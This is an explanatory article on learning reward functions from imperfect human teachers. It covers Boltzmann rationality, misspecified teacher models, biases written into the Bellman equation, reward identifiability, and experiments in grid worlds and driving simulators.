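# Learning reward functions from imperfect human teachers: evidence from robots, driving and simulators

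## Learning a reward from an imperfect teacher

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot, a car or a program works out what a person wants from what the person does. The person, called the teacher, may drive a car along a motorway, guide a robot arm across a table by hand, push the arm away from a laptop, pick the better of two recorded drives, or rate a drive out of ten. From this input the machine estimates a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or whole trajectory according to how good it is. It then plans its behaviour to score well by that rule. People slip, misjudge and misunderstand while they teach, so every estimate rests on some assumption about their mistakes.

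Papers often conflate three tasks: learning what a driver wants, predicting what the driver will do next, and training a policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) directly on the driver's input. A learned reward can be badly wrong and still predict behavior well. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

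### Why engineers infer a reward

The alternative is to write the reward function by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted this would work for motorway driving. A driver balances the gap to the car in front, the distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A handwritten reward needs an exact weight for each, and although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither felt able to specify the weights.

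In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For nine of the reward functions, they could compare the score for a car that stays parked with the score for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which each function scores driving and staying parked equally. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of the functions came from a racing game, where that standard hardly applies.

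One argument for such lenient penalties is that a car penalised heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In practice, all eight teams that described their process used a cruder method, adjusting the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour satisfied them.

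Hand-written rewards are still the norm in driving research, according to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which lists speed, lane tracking and collision avoidance as typical terms. Language models can now draft these terms, but setting their weights remains difficult. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, changed only the weights in reward functions written by a language model. This could bring nearly all of them, including ones that had produced poor driving, into close agreement with a good reward function, but it was not always enough.

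The other alternative is to copy the teacher's actions, which is called behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction, but not what to do at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that infers a reward may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can look for such roads anywhere. Copying also suffers from drift, because small errors take the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. It also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. Copying is still simple and effective where demonstrations are plentiful and conditions stay much the same.

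### Trajectories, features and weights

For a car, a state might include its position, heading and speed, and those of nearby vehicles. An action is a command to the steering, throttle or brake. A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions, such as one drive or one arm movement.

Most of the methods start from a linear reward. The engineer picks features, which are measurable quantities such as speed or whether the car has just hit something, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

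r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … = w · φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of the trajectory and w lists their weights, so learning a reward means finding the few numbers in w. Some later systems replace the hand-picked features with a neural network.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that a single total reward hides trade-offs that real vehicles must handle separately, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses ordered objectives instead of a sum. The objection has some merit, because in a sum with positive weights on speed and distance, enough extra speed can always offset a smaller gap.

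Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three methods for doing it when the behaviour is optimal. Abbeel and Ng asked for less. Their expert tries to maximise a linear reward and need not succeed. Their algorithm searches for a policy whose expected feature totals, μ(π), come within a small distance ε of the expert's totals, μ_E. For any weight vector of length at most 1,

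|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

so the policy earns nearly the same reward as the expert, even if nobody ever learns the true weights. But the bound cuts both ways. A policy that matches a clumsy driver's totals will score within ε of the clumsy driver. To do better than the teacher, the machine needs some account of how the teacher's behaviour falls short of what the teacher wants.

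### The noisily rational model

The usual account is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality: a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced:

P(ξ | r) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)), summing over every possible trajectory ξ′

β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the person chooses a trajectory uniformly at random. As β grows, the person chooses the best trajectories more often, and at infinity never makes a mistake. For finite β, a trajectory worth one unit more than another is e^β times as likely, so when β is positive, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. An engineer who sets β too high will treat each choice as stronger evidence of the person's reward function than it is.

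In a comparison the person sees two trajectories, A and B, and the sum has only two terms:

P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

Only the difference in reward counts. (A rival model has people judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, instead of by its total reward.)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that many other kinds of input fit the same formula, provided the engineer states which options the person had and which robot trajectory each option stands for. When a person pushes a robot arm in mid-movement, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push stands for the arm's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new position. Hitting an emergency stop is a choice between the robot's original plan and a trajectory in which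 the robot follows the plan until the stop and then stays still. In a variant from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), the person sees the whole plan first and chooses the step at which to halt it, so each possible stopping time is an option. When people praise or punish a robot, they tend to judge it against what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a preference for the expected trajectory over the one the robot carried out.

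When chance events affect the outcome, a demonstrator cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance. A driver, for example, cannot know exactly what other cars will do. Ghosal and colleagues therefore apply the exponential rule to one action at a time, scoring each action by its immediate reward plus the reward the demonstrator can expect afterwards.

The exponential form has long been used in economics and psychology, where Bradley and Terry applied it to paired comparisons in 1952. Jeon and colleagues also derive it by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β. This derivation is a good reason to use the formula when nothing more is known about a teacher, but it is not evidence that people err in this pattern.

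### One answer, worked through

Suppose a car's reward has two features, speed and distance to other cars, each scaled from 0 to 1. The engineer considers two possible weight vectors. The hurried one, (3, 1), puts three times as much weight on speed as on distance, and the cautious one, (1, 3), does the reverse. Before asking anything, the car gives each a probability of one half.

The teacher watches two drives. In drive A the car overtakes, with speed 0.9 and distance 0.3. In drive B it stays back, with speed 0.5 and distance 0.8. The teacher picks B. Under the hurried weights, the reward for A is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.0. With β = 1, the comparison formula gives the following.

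| Weights (speed, distance) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of picking B | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (3, 1) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Cautious (1, 3) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observed answer, then rescales the results so they add up to one. For the cautious weights, that is 0.5 × 0.75 divided by (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.33), or about 0.69. A second identical answer would raise this probability to 0.84.

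With β = 5, a single answer raises the probability of the cautious weights to 0.97. With an infinite β, that answer rules out the hurried weights permanently, even if the teacher pressed the wrong button.

### How teachers go wrong

Pressing the wrong button is a random slip, which the noisily rational model describes well. Such slips have no consistent direction, so their effect averages out as the teacher gives more answers.

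When a teacher's errors consistently lean in one direction, more data can make the inferred reward less accurate. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, cares about it, and leaves it to the last day. They ran IRL under the assumption that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, the program assigned a very high probability to her caring little about the work. When she finally did it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because under that assumption only a lot of noise could explain the whole sequence. A version that allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate unpleasantness never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

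False beliefs also push behaviour in one direction, but the person is acting sensibly on what they believe. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed; a program that assumes the person knew this will conclude that they wanted a walk. With machines, the most important belief is often about what the controls do. A driver who thinks the car stops faster than it does will brake late, and a program that overlooks this may infer that the driver likes small gaps. Researchers call the driver's beliefs about how the car responds the driver's internal dynamics. People can also fail to notice an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who sees only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy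 packaging and paying more. Similarly, if the teacher choosing between the two drives above had driven B without knowing that overtaking was possible, the choice would carry no information about the weights.

The interface can also make demonstrations less accurate. Someone who moves a many-jointed arm with a small joystick may know exactly what the arm should do but be unable to make it do so. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the difficulty of giving a demonstration depends on the task and the controls, and that answering a comparison may be much easier, so using one β for everything makes little sense. A limited interface can also bias the learned reward. If the joystick cannot tilt the gripper but the program assumes that it can, the program may infer that the teacher dislikes tilting.

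Finally, the teacher may care about something that the features omit. Perhaps the teacher chose drive B because it was smoother. With no feature for comfort, the car attributes the choice to distance and moves towards the cautious weights. The teacher has made no mistake, but the car cannot distinguish this choice from a mistaken one.

All of these except the random slips are forms of misspecification, in which the machine's assumptions about the teacher or the reward do not match the truth. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) says that most IRL algorithms rest on one of three models of behaviour, all of which in effect assume that people are optimal apart from noise, and concludes that these models will be wrong in most real situations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) still describes a noisily rational demonstrator as a common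 assumption in the field.

### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect teacher's behaviour would not fully determine the reward. If the machine looks only for weights that make this behaviour optimal, it can set every weight to zero, since all behaviour is then equally good. The scale of the weights is also undetermined, because β and the reward appear only as a product in the formulas above. For example, weights of (1, 3) with β = 5 predict the same choices as weights of (5, 15) with β = 1.

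Other changes are harder to spot. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued the changes to a reward function that different kinds of data cannot reveal, however much data there is. A well-known one is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less. If Φ is higher nearer the motorway exit, the car gains a bonus for approaching the exit and loses it for moving away. Over a long drive the extra terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting point. The total reward of every drive from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best drive remains the best.

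Several reward functions can fit the same data, but this is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues propose testing whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If they all lead to the same policy, it does not matter which one the machine learned. Problems arise when the machine moves somewhere new. Motorway demonstrations do not show how much room to give a cyclist, so two reward functions can score every motorway drive the same but score drives in town very differently.

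Russell observed in 1998 that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that, for an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, narrow the possible rewards. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), the robot identifies the features it learned poorly from the demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that target them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026) drops the probability formula and works with the whole set of rewards compatible with several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal.

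### Grid worlds

Researchers usually test such ideas first in a grid world, a small simulated map of cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Abbeel and Ng used a map of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward, and gave each move a 30% chance of failing. Freedman and colleagues used four maps of 20 by 20 cells, with lava to avoid and a goal in one corner.

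Small simulated maps are attractive partly because they make it feasible to compute the sum in the demonstration formula exactly. That sum runs over every trajectory the teacher could have produced, and a real arm or car has too many to sum exactly. Ghosal and colleagues could update the probability of each of 1,000 candidate reward functions exactly, so errors in the result came from the model of the teacher and not from approximation. The researcher also knows the true reward, the one the teacher is actually pursuing, because the researcher wrote it. This makes it possible to measure policy regret, the amount of true reward lost by acting on the learned one. The teacher is usually a program as well, so it can give thousands of demonstrations, but it makes only the kinds of mistake its programmer thought to include.

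## What theory and grid-world experiments predict

No engineer has an exact model of how people err, so it matters how much an inexact model distorts the learned reward. Every improvement to the model helps if the damage shrinks along with the error, but if even a slight error can ruin the reward, improvements will not help until the model is perfect. Much of the work on this question dates from 2019 to 2022 and comes from researchers around Anca Dragan at the University of California, Berkeley, who relied mainly on proofs and simulated teachers.

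### How a tiny error can do great damage

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied a program that picks the reward parameters w (the weights, if the reward is linear) under which the recorded actions are most probable, given its model of the teacher. The paper measured the model's error by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the actions the teacher really takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If a driver overtakes half the time and the model assumes 60%, the divergence is about 0.02.

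In the worst case, a nearly correct model of the teacher can still lead to a very wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any finite set of recorded actions, any assumed model and any ε above zero, there is a possible teacher whose behavior stays within a divergence of ε from the model in every state and under every reward. The recorded actions are that teacher's most likely ones, but the squared distance between the teacher's true reward parameters and the fitted ones is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters.

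The proof constructs this teacher explicitly. Suppose the recording contains a throttle setting of 0.4137. Hong and colleagues start from the assumed model, choose a reward far from the fitted one, and give the teacher a strong preference for settings extremely close to 0.4137 under that reward alone. This range is so narrow that the teacher's overall behaviour hardly changes, which keeps the divergence tiny. But the recorded action falls inside the range, so the distant reward becomes the true explanation of the data, and a program that doesn't know about this preference will fail to infer that reward.

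A real driver is unlikely to strongly prefer 0.4137 to 0.4136, let alone to do so only at the settings in the recording. Hong and colleagues make the same objection to their own construction. The theorem still shows that a small divergence alone does not guarantee that the learned reward is safe.

### When the damage stays in proportion

The same paper proves a reassuring result under an extra condition, called strong log-concavity. Picture the logarithm of an action's probability as a landscape over the possible reward parameters. The condition requires this landscape to curve downwards everywhere, in every direction, by at least some fixed amount c. Then

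E‖ŵ − w\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π\* ‖ π̂)]

Here w\* is the true parameters, ŵ the fitted ones, π\* the teacher's real behaviour and π̂ the assumed behaviour. The average on the left is over possible sets of demonstrations, and the one on the right is over the states the teacher visits, with both behaviours taken at the true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

With unlimited data, the bound follows in two steps. The fitted parameters ŵ maximize the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the teacher's actions, and because of the curvature, that average is lower at the true parameters w\* by at least (c/2)‖ŵ − w\*‖². No model can give the teacher's actions a higher average log-probability than the teacher's own probabilities do, and at w\* the assumed model falls short of this maximum by exactly the KL divergence. The difference between the averages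 at ŵ and w\* therefore cannot exceed the KL divergence, and rearranging gives the bound.

The argument fails without the curvature, because two distant parameter values can then fit the teacher's behaviour almost equally well. A minute change in the model can reverse which one fits better, and the estimate jumps from one to the other. Hong and colleagues found a natural example in a three-by-three grid. Moving up from the centre is the best action when the unknown reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so a teacher who moves up gives evidence for both the low and the high range.

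A flat landscape is just as bad, because c is then zero and the bound gives no guarantee. In the earlier example, where the teacher preferred the slower of two drives, the drives' rewards differ by 1.1 under weights of (1, 3) and also under weights of (3.5, 5), so that comparison cannot separate the two sets of weights. Taken literally, the condition must hold for every state and action, and no single two-way comparison can meet it when there are two weights to learn. The two-step argument requires curvature only on average over many different situations, which is more reasonable. It still leaves out the ambiguity between rewards that fit the same behaviour, because Hong and colleagues assume that the true parameters are identifiable.

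They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the teacher misjudges what actions do, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the teacher's transition probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. A similar bound covers shortsightedness. So a small bias causes a small divergence, but the constants are huge. With the five actions, top reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98 from the paper's grid worlds, the multiplier is 75,000.

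The grid-world experiments were much more encouraging than these constants. On three maps of 8 by 4 cells, the agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of moves went astray. The program knew everything except the value of the goal. An overconfident teacher, who underestimated the chance of going astray, headed for the goal when the waypoint was the wiser choice, while a shortsighted teacher settled for the waypoint. In both cases the reward error rose with the divergence, and less than proportionally. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the teacher's false belief did, since the same false belief changes behaviour more on some maps than on others. (The pattern recurred in a lunar landing game, including with a model of real players.)

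All of this concerns the distance between reward parameters. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because lost reward cannot be bounded when the machine may later work in an unknown environment. Some environment will always magnify a small disagreement between two rewards.

### Why it is worse to trust the teacher too much

One obvious way the most common model can be wrong is in its rationality coefficient, β. Suppose a teacher picks an option that is one unit worse than the alternative under the true reward but one unit better under a rival reward. The model gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^β) under the true reward and 1/(1 + e^−β) under the rival. The choice therefore multiplies the odds of the rival by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 10.

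The mistakes of a mostly competent teacher may not cancel out, even though a correct answer to the same question would multiply the odds the other way by the same factor. For example, a different rival reward might make the two options equally good, giving each answer a probability of one half. If a teacher answers five such questions and gets four right, the true reward is ahead of this rival by 2.5 to 1 when the program assumes β = 1, and by 1.15 to 1 when it assumes β = 0.1. At β = 10, the single mistake puts the rival ahead by nearly 700 to 1.

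The reason is that raising β can increase the probability of a correct answer only from one half to one, but can push the probability of a mistake arbitrarily close to zero. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when the teacher makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They also argue that a low β does no harm when the teacher is perfect, because the true reward remains the best fit at any β. This claim is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and a reward that favours the chosen option by a wider margin fits better than the true one. With a low β, correct answers do still favour a reward that ranks the options correctly over one that reverses them, but the evidence builds up more slowly.

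In simulations on a coloured grid, the program inferred a reward from five answers. It either assumed β = 1 or first estimated β from practice tasks with a known reward. Estimating β made a large difference when teachers were very noisy. When teachers were more reliable than the program assumed, policy regret barely increased, although the learned reward values were further from the true ones.

Underestimating β can hurt learning when the program chooses its own questions. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a teacher whose demonstrations were very noisy (β = 0.1) and whose comparisons were very reliable (β = 10). A program that assumed β = 1 for both could not tell which kind of question would be more informative, and in this case the choice of questions mattered more than how the program interpreted the answers. Even when both kinds of input had the same β, comparisons were more informative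 than demonstrations if the teacher was noisy, and less informative if the teacher was reliable. Comparisons work better with noisy teachers because a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative, while a demonstration leaves room for many uninformative actions.

### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the idea with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw a 10-by-10 board of coloured tiles and a list showing how many points each colour was worth, with a bonus of 250 points for reaching the far corner within 25 steps. They each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five such lists.

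The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The board advanced six steps a second, and if the person pressed no key in time, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, people had unlimited time, and the screen showed both routes and the number of steps spent on each colour.

For each of the five lists of points, the program estimated β from the person's answers on the other four, then used that estimate to infer the points on the remaining list. Compared with assuming β = 1, this gave a better reward from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and a much better one when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The study still illustrates that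 the same person can need a different β for each kind of input. Estimating β required practice tasks in which the person pursued a reward the program had already been given, and the paper leaves open how to estimate it when such tasks are impractical.

### Writing a bias into the Bellman equation

A single number for reliability cannot express a consistent leaning. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore wrote biases into the equation that defines good planning. A perfect planner values a state by the Bellman equation:

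V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over every possible next state s′

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes, when the agent takes the best action. A person can get any part of this equation wrong.

| Bias | Change to the equation | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A weighted average, with weights that grow as e^(β × value), replaces the maximum | Better actions are only more likely |
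| Illusion of control | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled, with n above 1 | The person treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
| Optimism | P gains a factor that grows with the value of the outcome | The person expects good luck |
| Shortsightedness | γ falls, or planning stops after h steps | Later rewards count for little |
| Attention to extremes | A maximum replaces the sum of present and future reward | The person pursues the best moment, not the best total |

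Changing the reward term produces loss aversion, which prospect theory describes in human choices under risk. The strength of each bias is adjustable, so a researcher can simulate a mildly or severely biased teacher and measure how much worse inference gets. Ghosal and colleagues used several of these biases in simulations. Estimating β helped with shortsighted teachers and with those who attended to extremes, even though no value of β describes either bias exactly. With both biases together, it cut normalised regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random. Estimating β did not help with optimistic teachers.

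### What a biased teacher can reveal

Chan and colleagues found that a program given the exact form and strength of a teacher's bias can learn more from that teacher than from a perfectly rational one. In their tests on 20 small random decision problems, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which this happened, given enough data.

The smallest example has one state and two actions. One action earns an unknown positive amount and the other earns nothing. A perfect teacher always takes the first, so an observer can't tell whether it is worth 1 or 3. A noisily rational teacher with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. With enough observations, the observer can work out the amount from how often the teacher makes a mistake.

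Shortsightedness can reveal preferences in a similar way. In a grid with a large reward far off and a small one close by, a perfect planner heads for the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth anything. The detour is a mistake, but it shows that the planner values the small reward.

Chan and colleagues repeated the test in a driving simulator. The simulated driver's task was to merge into the right lane, where two slower cars were travelling, and the program had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. The program was given the number of steps ahead that the driver planned. The information gain in the table is at most 1.386, which would mean the program had identified the weight with certainty.

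| Driver's planning horizon (steps) | Information gained about the weight | Similarity of learned to true weights (1 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

With a seven-step horizon, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight, so the program learned almost nothing. With shorter horizons, a driver who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake the car in front. The last column needs more caution because it comes from a separate method that began its search at the true weights, so it measures whether the method stayed near them, not whether it could have found them. The whole experiment also used a program as the driver.

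Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally, for instance shortsightedly, when they demonstrate. That would suit a simulator better than a motorway.

### How a wrong model can be worse than none

These gains depend on knowing the teacher's bias. When Chan and colleagues gave the program the usual noisily rational model of the teacher, with β = 10, it learned so poorly from biased teachers that in some cases it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its initial beliefs.

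In the grid with two rewards, the shortsighted teacher walks to the near one because the far one lies beyond the teacher's planning horizon. A program that assumes the teacher plans far ahead infers that the far reward cannot be worth much more. If the program starts with 64 equally likely candidate reward functions, a few large updates in the wrong direction can lower the probability of the true one from 1 in 64 to 1 in many thousands.

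Part of this damage probably comes from the high β rather than the missing bias. Chan and colleagues scored the program by the probability it gave to the true reward. This measure severely penalizes misplaced confidence, and β = 10 makes the program very confident. Ghosal and colleagues found that lowering the assumed β narrowed the gap for shortsighted teachers. An engineer who suspects a bias but cannot identify it can at least lower β to make the program less confident.

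An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. In many of the tests by Chan and colleagues, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength beat the noisily rational model. A program that modelled a fixed planning horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse, also beat it. This fits the reassuring theorem, where a smaller divergence gives a tighter bound on the error.

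### Options the teacher never considered

A program can also have the right β and no bias to worry about, and still be wrong about which options the teacher had. Freedman and colleagues, whose shopper overlooked the cheap peanuts, sorted such mistakes into five classes and simulated 24 cases of each. They measured the reward lost compared with a program that knew the teacher's real options. In every class the median loss was zero, because the error was usually too small to change the robot's best route. The averages differed greatly:

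| Was the best option open to the teacher? | Options the program assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the teacher's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the teacher's options, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the teacher's options, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the teacher's options, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the teacher's options, plus others | 2.059 |

A negative loss means that the mistake happened to help. The last row is so much worse because in that case the teacher's choice can be the worst option on the program's list. Suppose a teacher can show only two poor routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. If every other route on the program's list is shorter and has less lava, the program infers that the teacher likes long walks and lava, which is the opposite of the truth. When the list includes everything the teacher could have done,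 it also contains the route the teacher rejected, so the chosen route is not the worst on the list. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list.

The researchers drew most of these lists at random, but in one test they based them on a plausible human habit. The simulated teacher took the word "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, so it considered only routes that ended there. The program treated the goal as one feature among several, so its list also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. From the teacher's long walk through lava, the program inferred that the teacher had rejected this safer route, and the resulting loss was 0.666.

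### Learning the bias from data

If assuming a bias is risky, a program might instead learn the teacher's bias and reward function together. But either one can explain the same behavior. A teacher who walks to the nearer reward may be shortsighted or may prefer that reward, and one demonstration is not enough to tell which.

Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried to separate the two in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They used demonstrations from many similar tasks, assuming that a person plans the same way in each. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the bias. Chan and colleagues report that the method improved very little on the noisily rational model, and that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the neural network they used in place of an exact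 planner. It is therefore unclear how much the idea limited the results and how much the network did. Chan and colleagues avoided the question by giving their program a perfect model of the bias, so their results measure how much knowing the bias could help, not whether a program can learn it well enough to benefit.

### People who teach on purpose

A demonstrator who knows a robot is watching may behave differently from one who is just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue the reward, and pedagogic if they choose actions that will inform the learner.

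Suppose a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and must infer whether walking on the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it began undecided and assumes the person is literal, it should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it should be certain that grass is forbidden, but it may be wrong if the person was in fact literal.

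Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general whenever person and robot share the same payoff, for example the accuracy of what the robot learns. From best to worst, the pairs rank as follows:

1. pedagogic person, robot that expects one
2. pedagogic person, robot that expects a literal one
3. literal person, robot that expects one
4. literal person, robot that expects a pedagogic one

Each step in the ranking follows from a definition. The first pair beats the second because its robot responds in the best possible way to a pedagogic person. The second does at least as well as the third because a pedagogic person helps a literal-minded robot at least as much as a literal person does. The third beats the last because its robot responds in the best possible way to a literal person.

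To check the ranking, they used data from 60 people recruited online for an experiment that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Participants moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others were told that another person would see their route and use it on a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. This second group demonstrated which colours were safe by visiting several of them and sometimes looping over them.

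The combination predicted to do worst did so. But with both groups, the robot that expected literal people did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant for the people who were trying to teach. With simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the robot that expected teaching had done better.

Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In a simulation of that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. That would still have kept it ahead, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. A blend of the two models predicted people's moves much better, but giving it to this robot did not improve its guesses about the reward.

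This last result shows that predicting behaviour is different from learning what someone wants, and Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at the first and worse at the second. Their example, put in terms of driving, has nine recorded drivers, three hurried and six cautious. Two of the hurried drivers overtake and one follows the car in front. Two of the cautious drivers follow and four drop back. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another wrongly predicts that two thirds of cautious drivers follow, and fits the recorded behaviour only a quarter as well.

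The reward is uncertain only for the three drivers who followed. Starting from equal odds, the accurate model gives each of them an even chance of being cautious. The inaccurate model gives two-to-one odds that each is cautious, which is the true ratio among them. It does better because its error cancels the program's error of starting from equal odds when two thirds of the drivers were cautious. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would have reached the same answer. The example is therefore more a warning against choosing a model by its predictions alone than a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

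### Teachers who are never optimal, or not yet

Two papers from May 2026 do not assume that a teacher's behaviour is fixed and near-optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the choice formula with a declared limit, ε, on how far each teacher's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The program keeps every reward function under which all the teachers are within their limits, then picks the one that best separates the teachers from a poor baseline policy.

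In a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, each simulated teacher knew how to use one portal and otherwise walked, ignoring the other 19. No teacher came close to the best policy, but together they covered all of its parts. The score was how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of teachers rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method based on the noisily rational model, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high reward to whatever the teachers do often, and these teachers mostly walked past portals.

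The new method doesn't need a detailed model of how people err, but someone still has to judge how badly they err to set the limits. The method's guarantees assume that these limits are valid. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. The paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a teacher who is still finding out what works, such as someone trying different kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. A program can then learn which option is best by assuming it is whatever the person chose last. If the person's total loss after T choices is at most f(T), the program's total loss is at most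 1 + f(T).

This is closer to copying than to learning a reward, and under the same assumption no method can do much better. For any method of estimating how good each option is, there is some learner for whom the average error never shrinks. Someone who has settled on thrillers will choose them every time, whether they like thrillers a little more than comedies or a lot more, so their choices don't reveal the size of the difference.

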